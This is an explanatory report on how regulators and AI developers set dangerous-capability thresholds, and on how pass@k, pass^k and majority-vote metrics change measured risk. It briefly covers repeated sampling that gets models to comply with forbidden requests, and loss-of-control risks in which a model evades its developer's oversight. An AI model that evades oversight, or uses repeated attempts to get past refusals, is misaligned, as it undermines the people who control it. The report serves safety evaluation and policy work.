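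Compute used after training doesn't count toward the threshold either. An attacker can have a model try fifty times and keep the one success, and the extra compute that produced the better result won't be counted. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine this loophole and three others: fine-tuning, reusing one model to train another, and expanding an existing model. The AI Act partly closes those three, because its total includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data before release.

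A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a model needs for a given level of ability, so models below the threshold become more capable every year. Meanwhile, bigger budgets push more models over it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and reported that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. Raising the threshold would keep the list short, but it would also exclude more of the small models that better algorithms have made capable. The Act also allows supplementing compute with benchmarks of what models can do.

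California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, which would take the 20,000 chips in the example almost five months. The state's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and New York uses a similar test. Revenue indicates which developers can afford to comply, but a small company's model could be just as dangerous.

### Counting the users

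The EU has a second route into the systemic-risk class, which includes an explicit test of access. The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for this decision. Most concern the model itself, including its size, training data, test results, autonomy and tools. The last two concern its reach, namely whether it has a high impact on the EU market and how many registered end-users it has. The Commission must presume a high impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

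In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission explains that a model behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risks through its reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). A weaker model with millions of users can therefore face the same duties as a stronger one with few. Passing the 10,000 mark isn't decisive, because the Commission assesses all the criteria together.

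User numbers are a rough measure of who can get a dangerous ability. A chatbot that 10,000 accounting firms use would meet the presumption, although its filters might keep all of them from getting an exploit. A model with open weights might have no registered users, because people can download it without an account and remove its refusals. The test fits harms that grow with ordinary use, such as discrimination or false information, better than it fits a weapon that one determined group builds.

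### Europe's instructions for writing a threshold

Once a model is in the class, its developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks. Most of the relevant companies have agreed to do this by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter requires signatories to set thresholds called "systemic risk tiers". Each tier must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far.

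The Code does not fix a level for any tier, or a success rate, and leaves companies to decide how much risk they will accept. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writing the tiers down in advance still stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited, because the Code lets companies update their frameworks if they record the changes and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. Anthropic amended its policy three times in the months after its February 2026 rewrite.

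Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover, and have a model restricted or recalled. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Developers still decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. It would help most with the success rate a model must reach before a developer says it "can" do a task, because every developer has to choose that rate, even if it doesn't publish it.

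The Code is more specific about test conditions and requires testers to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario could. A good prompt and some common tools might be enough to match a gang without programmers, but to match a state intelligence service, testers may need to fine-tune the model and let it make many attempts. Testers could therefore correctly conclude that the same model has an ability in one scenario and lacks it in the other.

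The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" among the model propensities that are possible sources of risk. This concerns models that fail when people depend on them, whereas under a weapons threshold the worry grows as the model fails less often. The Code gives access a larger role, with sources of risk that include the release strategy, the number of users, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. Developers also have to run quick tests at set points during a model's life, and they may define those points by changes in user access.

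One provision directly tests marginal risk. A developer need not follow the Code's rules on protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain nothing that was not already freely available.

### What California and New York count as a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that risk and leaves the thresholds to the developer. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it must be a risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model's part in the incident has to be of a listed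 kind:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore depends on both what the model can do and what someone could foresee. The risk exists only if the model is capable of the listed conduct at least once. The law doesn't mention reliability or access, but both affect whether the risk is foreseeable. A model that gives expert-level weapons advice in one answer out of fifty, and only to a few staff in a locked laboratory, might not create a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths.

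Some dangerous uses fall outside the definition. A model that makes human hackers far more productive, but never attacks without their supervision, doesn't fit the cyber item. The EU's Code would cover it, since it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for human attackers. The single-incident rule can also exclude harm from widely available abilities. If a cheap exploit service helped a thousand gangs steal two million dollars each, they would take two billion dollars in total, but no single theft would come near the limit.

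California's law also sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of large general-purpose model that chatbots run on). A developer can therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook contains the same instructions, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives them.

New York's RAISE Act was at first stricter than California's law in one respect. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", for which it set the human toll at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.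 Like California's law, it mainly requires companies to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents, so the company's own framework again sets the trigger for holding a model back.

### Shared red lines

The threshold for biological weapons is the closest thing to a common one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, and found slight variations on one idea. A model crosses the threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. This measures whether such help is possible, and it takes accessibility into account by specifying a user with little training.

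The companies agreed much less on the details. All of them required "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgment about how much help qualifies. Only Amazon and Meta had wording about reliability. Amazon's threshold was help that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and one of Meta's scenarios had small groups who could "consistently execute" complex laboratory procedures. On a strict reading, a model that enabled one novice in fifty to complete the work might cross the other companies' thresholds but not Amazon's.

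They also chose different baselines: OpenAI and Anthropic compared the model with the tools available in a fixed year, and Amazon and Meta with those currently available. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide a growing danger, because each new model may add little to the one before it while the total keeps rising. A fixed year avoids this but may become unrealistic as everyone's tools improve, and the Forum does not choose between the two.

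Microsoft's levels put the user's skill and the weapon's severity on one scale, so helping a less skilled user or enabling a worse weapon could raise the rating by the same amount. A model was a medium risk if it gave an expert some help with a known weapon. It was a high risk if an expert could use it to build a novel weapon, or if someone with a general science education could use it to build a known one. It was a critical risk if it helped an expert make a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known one.

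The Forum recommends using its shared threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, and basing that decision on several kinds of evidence, since a single test is unlikely to settle it. It does not treat the threshold as the point where an attack becomes likely, because an attacker would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, which AI advice does not supply.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, attaches firmer consequences to its thresholds. Its "red lines" mark intolerable risks, and a developer whose model crosses one should suspend development, deployment or both. Its "yellow lines" give early warning and call for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The analysis of each risk covers the environment in which the model operates, the source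 of the threat and the ability the model contributes. Because the first two factors include who can use the model and against what, a capability score alone does not place a model in the red zone. When the laboratory tested leading models that July, it placed them all in the green and yellow zones.

### Measuring without a trigger

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), under which developers judge a model by its marginal risk and set the acceptable level themselves. CSIS explains marginal risk using a ladder. Each possible attacker starts partway up, depending on the money, skill, equipment and materials they already have, and a model adds rungs. A marginal-risk figure therefore means little without a specified attacker. A model might take a small group most of the way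 up but add almost no risk from a state laboratory that climbed the same rungs years ago.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government and compares them with one another. Its September 2025 assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek covered performance, cost, security and adoption. The cost and adoption figures are relevant to who can use an ability, but the assessment didn't set a score at which a model would become too dangerous to release. CSIS recommends that CAISI coordinate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. Such tests would measure access much more directly than a ranking of models does.

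The UK AI Security Institute likewise measures abilities and leaves the thresholds to others. For cyberattacks, one of its main measures is how long a task models can complete by themselves. The result depends on the reliability testers require, because a model can complete longer tasks if they accept a lower success rate. In biology, the institute has compared models with human experts and measured how much models help beginners. According to CSIS, one study found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

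Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the same odds ratio can describe very different changes. If 20 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, multiplying the odds by 4.7 means that about 54 percent succeed with the model. If only 1 percent succeed with the internet alone, about 4.5 percent succeed with the model. A threshold for "meaningful" help might include the first case and exclude the second, but a regulator could not tell from the ratio alone which one applied.

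| Rule or body | What triggers a duty or decision | Main dimension | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute | More than 10²⁵ training operations | None directly | EU law, which the Commission can amend |
| EU AI Act, designation | Equivalent capability or impact, including the number of users | Accessibility of the model, among other criteria | The Commission, case by case |
| EU Code of Practice | A measurable capability tier | Existence, under conditions that match the attacker | Each developer |
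| California and New York | A foreseeable risk of one very large incident | Existence, with reliability and access implied | The law for the harm, each developer for the ability |
| Frontier Model Forum, biology | Significant help for non-experts | Existence, for an unskilled user | Each developer |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A yellow or red line | Existence and accessibility | The framework's drafters |
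| NIST AI 800-1 | Marginal risk above an acceptable level | Accessibility, compared with existing tools | Each developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; it reports task length and help to users | Reliability and uplift | Nobody |
| CAISI | None; it compares models | Performance, with some evidence on access | Nobody |

### How OpenAI fits its thresholds to the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as its published framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework it gives the EU. It applies to models above the legal compute thresholds, mainly those that OpenAI has released. In some cases, it also covers models used internally, for the risk that they get around human oversight. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold and can require safeguards for a model that is never released.

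OpenAI's risk categories follow the EU's list of cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control also includes California's list of crimes, covering autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI uses California's harm figures too, but mentions only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries.

OpenAI is less successful at making its tiers measurable. It describes them as "measurable thresholds" that seek to quantify a model's abilities, but the cyber and weapons tiers contain no score or success rate. Like the Preparedness Framework, the document omits the passing scores for the tests behind them. It also has no tiers for manipulation. The Code lets developers use other criteria for some risks, but it requires tiers for four, including manipulation. OpenAI may have included manipulation tiers in the full version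 for the AI Office. In public, it says only that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The legal document does cover changes in how people use a model. OpenAI commits to updating its report to the EU if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example it gives is that the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, has materially increased the risk. That could happen without further training, and so without any change in the model's score on a capability test.

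## What do pass@1 and pass@k measure?

The success rate in a capability test depends on how many attempts the testers allow and how many of those must succeed. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* do. Pass@1 and pass^k measure reliability, while pass@k with a large *k* comes close to measuring whether the capability exists at all. None of them measures how widely available the capability is.

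### One task, many attempts

Suppose a model completes a task with probability *p* each time it tries, and no attempt affects another. For that task:

- pass@1 = *p*
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
- pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For the model that writes a working exploit once in fifty tries, *p* is 0.02 and pass@50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. It is below 100 percent because one success in fifty is an average, and some runs of fifty contain none. The improved model, with *p* = 0.9, has a pass@2 of 99 percent but a pass^10 of only 35 percent.

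*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k common in AI testing. They gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, 164 programming problems with automatic tests. For three of the problems, they report the chance that a single attempt passes: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The other values in this table come from the formulas.

| Chance per attempt | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
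|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 17% | 84% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | almost 0% |

With a hundred attempts, the first two problems look equally easy, although Codex fails the second five times out of six.

To score a whole benchmark, testers calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that averaging the success rates first and then applying the formula generally gives a different number. The difference can be large. Codex, for example, solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with a hundred, but putting 0.288 into the formula for pass@100 would have given almost 100 percent.

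### Estimating the chance from a limited number of attempts

Testers don't know *p*. They run *n* attempts at a task and count *c* successes. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put the observed rate, *c*/*n*, into the formula in place of *p*. Chen and colleagues recommend this instead:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, and the fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts and the testers want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them leave out both successes, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. Plugging in the observed success rate of 0.2 instead gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672.

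The plug-in method in effect draws five results with replacement, so the same failure can come up several times. The recommended estimator draws five separate results, as a real run of five attempts would.

The recommended estimator can be too high or too low in a single test, but it is correct on average. If *p* really is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672, and a test with two successes in ten gives an estimate of 0.778. But a model with that *p* gets exactly two successes only about 30 percent of the time. Averaged over all possible tests, the recommended estimator gives exactly 0.672, which is why statisticians call it unbiased, while the plug-in method gives about 0.594. Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in method's shortfall doesn't fully disappear even when *n* is more than five times *k*. The shortfall shrinks as *n* grows, so a laboratory using this method could raise a model's reported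 score just by running more attempts.

For pass^k, the unbiased estimator is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. The plug-in method tends to overestimate pass^k. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, it gives 0.328 for pass^5, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.222. Both unbiased estimators require at least *k* attempts at each task.

### Three models that all score 5 percent

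Three hypothetical models have the same pass@1 of 5 percent. Model A has a 5 percent chance on every task. Model B has a 10 percent chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others. Model C always succeeds on one task in twenty and never on the rest.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@30 | pass@k with unlimited attempts | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every task at 5% | 5% | 78.5% | 100% | 0.25% |
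| B: half the tasks at 10%, half at 0% | 5% | 47.9% | 50% | 0.5% |
| C: one task in twenty at 100%, the rest at 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For A, pass@30 is 1 − 0.95³⁰. For B, it is half of 1 − 0.9³⁰, because the other half of the tasks are never solved. Extra attempts don't help C. Pass@1 therefore doesn't determine pass@k, which also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. A is the best of the three at pass@30 and the worst at pass^2, because its successes are spread so widely that it can solve almost any task eventually but none dependably.

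Real models with equal scores can differ almost as much. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight independent runs of each model on financial auditing tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both had a pass@1 of 29 percent, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16 percent of the tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on practically none. Claude Opus 5.5, which led the benchmark with a pass@1 of 69 percent, solved 87 percent of the tasks at least once and 44 percent every time, so it could solve the other 43 percent but not reliably.

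Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. They argue that pass@k suits tasks where the aim is to find a solution, such as programming, but that a customer-service agent has to get the same kind of request right every time. On shop tasks, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61 percent and a pass^8 of about 25 percent. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2 percent, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

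Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models twenty times on each of 507 office tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89 percent of the tasks at least once. Its pass@1 was 52 percent and its pass^20 only 11 percent. Claude Opus 5 was moderately better on a single attempt, at 66.5 percent, but more than four times as good at pass^20, at 47.5 percent. (The pass^20 figures are plug-in estimates, so they are probably somewhat too high.)

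### How success grows with more attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems a weak model can solve when it gets repeated attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56 percent with 250 independent attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. But no model in the Pythia family solved any of the same contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

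Many attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. In the same study, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost about 11 dollars in total and fixed 29.6 percent of the faults, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o cost 39 dollars and fixed 24 percent.

Brown and colleagues found that success often rises along a regular curve:

pass@k ≈ exp(−*a* × *k*⁻ᵇ)

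The positive constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. The curve is a kind of power law because the negative logarithm of pass@k shrinks as a power of *k*. When pass@k is close to 100 percent, this logarithm nearly equals the failure rate, so with *b* = 0.5, halving the remaining failures takes about four times as many attempts.

This is puzzling, because the failure rate on any single task is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on individual maths problems and attempts to get models to answer forbidden requests. They trace the slower fall in the average failure rate to a small share of tasks on which *p* is tiny. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, so the remaining failures are increasingly on very hard ones.

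Suppose the tasks in a benchmark are spread evenly over every value of *p* from 0 to 1. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is then the integral of (1 − *p*)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(*k* + 1). This is a power law, even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially. After 99 attempts, 1 percent of the tasks remain unsolved on average, mostly those with a *p* of around 1 percent or less. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exponent *b* depends on how densely tasks are concentrated near *p* = 0. Without these hard tasks, the average failure rate does not follow a power law. For example, Llama 3 8B complied with every forbidden request within the allowed number of attempts, and the share of requests it still resisted fell faster than any power law.

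Developers want to know pass@k for far more attempts than they can run, because a model with millions of users may get the same dangerous request thousands of times. The usual method is to fit a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales, to the scores and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that such lines often predict success rates above 100 percent. One reason is that the power law may hold only at values of *k* larger than the testers tried.

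They instead estimate the spread of *p* across tasks. They assume it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes the even spread above, and fit the curve to the counts of successes and failures. They also give more attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes, because they learn almost nothing about pass@1000 from a task that a model solves a quarter of the time. Their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task than those from the older methods.

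Kazdan and colleagues assume that every task has a *p* above zero, so their forecasts always approach 100 percent as *k* grows, but the scores of models B and C never do. Their method can estimate how many attempts a rare success would take, but it can't show whether the model can do the hardest tasks at all.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a more general limit. If testers make *n* attempts at each task and keep only the tally of successes, the results determine pass@k up to *k* = *n*. Beyond that, different distributions of *p* nearly always fit the same tally but give different values of pass@k. In the simplest case, testers who make one attempt per task can't tell the three models apart, even with a million tasks. A second attempt per task would distinguish these three from each other, but not from some other models. Adding tasks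 makes the tally more precise, but determining pass@k at a larger *k* requires more attempts per task.

The uncertainty can be enormous. Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' data to work out what testers could have concluded from 16 attempts per task about the failure rate after 1,000. The highest failure rate that fitted the data was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. They also give a rougher bound that uses only the share of tasks still unsolved after 16 attempts. If that share is 20 percent, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anything from practically zero to 20 percent. They don't reject forecasts like Kazdan's, but they want researchers to report them separately from direct measurements because they depend on the assumed curve. On one set of school maths problems, such a forecast understated the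 remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

### Majority votes

Some developers report consensus@*k*, or majority voting, in which the model answers a question *k* times and the testers grade only the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method under the name "self-consistency", with 40 answers to each question.

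If a question has only two possible answers and *k* is odd, the vote is right when more than half of the attempts are:

consensus@k = the sum, over every *j* greater than *k*/2, of C(*k*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the majority of three independent answers is correct with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A model that is right 60 percent of the time scores 64.8 percent with three votes, and one that is right 40 percent of the time scores 35.2 percent. With 101 votes, they score about 98 and 2 percent. Voting therefore pushes the result on each question towards always right if *p* is above one half, and towards always wrong if it is below.

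When there are more than two answers, the correct one only needs to be the most common. A correct answer that the model gives 30 percent of the time will win the vote if the model's mistakes are scattered, but one that it gives 45 percent of the time will lose if the model makes the same mistake in half of its attempts. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states that, with unlimited votes, a question scores 1 if the correct answer is the model's most likely one, and 0 otherwise.

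Consensus@k is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can produce a correct answer at all. A model that finds the right answer once in fifty tries on average has a pass@50 of 64 percent, but that answer will nearly always lose the vote if the model often repeats the same wrong one. Brown and colleagues found this gap on hard maths problems. When they went from 100 answers to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the share solved by voting and the other selection methods they tried stayed at about 41 percent. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that the vote over 16 answers was right 78.4 percent of the time. In 43 percent of the cases where the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 answers was correct.

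A score based on voting measures the reliability of a larger system that always asks the model 101 times and takes a vote, not the reliability of the model itself. The model that scores 98 percent with 101 votes is still wrong in 40 percent of single attempts. Liu (2026) points out in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that agreement between answers isn't evidence that they are correct, because a model may make the same mistake every time. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that extra votes improve results on easy questions and worsen them on hard ones, so the score on a mixed test can rise and then fall as votes are added.

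Voting also requires answers that testers can match to each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Fifty attempts at an exploit may produce fifty different programs, with no majority.

A related family of measures counts how many attempts succeed, regardless of whether the answers agree. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes G-Pass@k, the chance that at least a chosen share of *k* attempts succeeds. This is pass@k if one success is enough and pass^k if every attempt must succeed. A developer that thinks pass@k too lenient and pass^k too strict could require, say, at least eight successes in ten attempts.

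### Independent attempts, and someone to find the success

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k hold only if the attempts are independent, each with the same chance of success. Testers can arrange this by starting every attempt afresh. Li and colleagues reset their simulated company databases each time, because a refund left over from one attempt could affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise states that the estimators are valid when earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones.

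A real attack may not meet this condition. Pass@50 overstates the danger if defenders notice the first failed attempt and block the next forty-nine, and understates it if an attacker reads the error messages, adjusts the prompt and does better than fifty fresh attempts would. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such learning from their forecasts.

Independent attempts also need some randomness to be useful. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. If it is so low that the model writes the same program every time, pass@100 is no higher than pass@1. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A report may therefore give pass@1 and pass@100 scores from different temperatures, and if it does, readers can't calculate either score from the other.

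Some scores labelled pass@k don't involve repeated attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the practice of running one program through many test cases and using the number of test cases as *n*. That measures how well a single attempt did, but doesn't show what a second attempt would do.

Pass@k also counts a task as solved even if nobody could have told which attempt was correct. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an "oracle" that already knows the tests and picks the best attempt. They tested a version of Codex that had extra training on correct code. It solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5 percent when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of a hundred. When they instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, it solved 44.5 percent. So most of the gain from repeated attempts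 depended on having a verifier, which is easier to get for an exploit than for a weapon recipe.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3 percent of the software faults in their benchmark, the automatic tests could give different verdicts on the same repair. Such errors matter more as *k* grows. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad attempts, a model that can't do the task has a 63 percent chance of appearing to succeed at least once in a hundred attempts.

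## Which success measures do developers and outside testers report?

OpenAI and Anthropic have usually given a model a dozen or more attempts at each hacking challenge, but only one at an AI research task. For biology, they have used several measures. Their 2025 reports, like Google's, rarely explained which score would put a model over a threshold, and the 2026 reports are only partly better. The best-known outside measure, METR's time horizon, is not tied to any company's threshold, and its value can change tenfold depending on the success rate testers require.

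### Twelve attempts, thirty or one

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how seven developers tested their models, and only two mentioned repeated attempts. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported pass@12 for capture-the-flag hacking challenges, consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions and often pass@1 for self-improvement tasks. Anthropic reported pass@30 for hacking challenges and pass@5 for a long-form virology test. Google DeepMind and Meta did not mention repeated attempts, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no tests.

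The newer documents are harder to compare. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explains the model's Critical cyber rating without giving a success rate or number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, includes an outside evaluation by METR (2026). METR had ten business days to test the model on five tasks, and asked whether AI was "dramatically" accelerating research at Anthropic. For its own time horizon measure, METR runs a model six times on each task, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

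| Document | Risk area | Measure | Attempts per task | Stated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini card (2025) | Cyber challenges | pass@12 | 12 | None |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini card (2025) | Biology, multiple choice | consensus@32 | 32 | None |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini card (2025) | AI self-improvement | Often pass@1 | Often 1 | None |
| Anthropic, system card (2025) | Cyber challenges | pass@30 | 30 | None |
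| Anthropic, system card (2025) | Long-form virology | pass@5 | 5 | Given for many biology tests, but mostly unexplained |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro report (2025) | Biology, multiple choice | Test scores | Not mentioned | None |
| Meta, scaling framework (2026) | Cyber challenges | pass@10 | 10 | 75% in any category leads to harder tests |
| OpenAI, overview for Astra (2026) | Cyber | Description in words | Not given | The Critical threshold, without a score |
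| METR, test of Opus 5.5 (2026) | AI research | Results on five tasks, with other evidence | Not given | "Dramatically" faster research |
| METR, time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Task length at 50% and 80% success | 6 | None |

Scores from different companies are comparable only if the models got the same number of attempts. A model that writes a working exploit once in fifty tries would score about 18 percent on Meta's pass@10, 22 percent on OpenAI's pass@12 and 45 percent on Anthropic's pass@30.

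The biology measures differ for a better reason. Pass@k is useless for multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random among four options has a more than 99.9 percent chance of being right at least once in 32 tries. A majority vote avoids this. It also fits the threat model, since a novice could ask the same question 32 times and take the most common answer without knowing any biology. Written protocols rarely match closely enough for a vote. Pass@5 instead gives credit for the best of five attempts. A novice often couldn't tell which attempt was best, though an expert probably could, so pass@5 may overstate how much the model would help a novice.

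### Why research tasks get fewer attempts

Finding the hidden text in a hacking challenge confirms that an attempt succeeded, so extra attempts are as useful to testers as they would be to an attacker. Each attempt at an AI research task may take hours of computing, and most thresholds for AI research concern steady contributions. These are plausible reasons for the difference, but the Future of Life Institute's comparison includes no explanation from either company.

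Anthropic once gave a reason for allowing models more tries at AI research tasks. It had planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because developers could probably improve a model with a 10 percent success rate until it succeeded far more often. Such a model would pass a given task about 65 percent of the time under the ten-try rule, and 10 percent of the time with a single attempt. By 2025, Anthropic was giving its models one attempt.

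The number of attempts allowed can change a score greatly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for a model given one attempt on its only AI research test. When it later recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

Success on a single attempt (pass@1) is a fair test of whether a researcher can hand a task to a model and trust the result, which is close to what OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement describes. But researchers can check much of their code by running it, so they can start several attempts and keep the best, as an attacker can. Pass@1 therefore probably understates how useful a model is for that kind of work.

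### How METR turns success rates into hours

METR reports how long a task can be before a model fails too often. It first pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

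chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and METR chooses *h* and β separately for each model to fit its successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. A larger β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. METR (2026) also gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

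horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the model works, which is usually several times shorter. A model can succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50 percent horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With more attempts, it might have solved about two-thirds of these tasks, but it was reliable on only about one-third.

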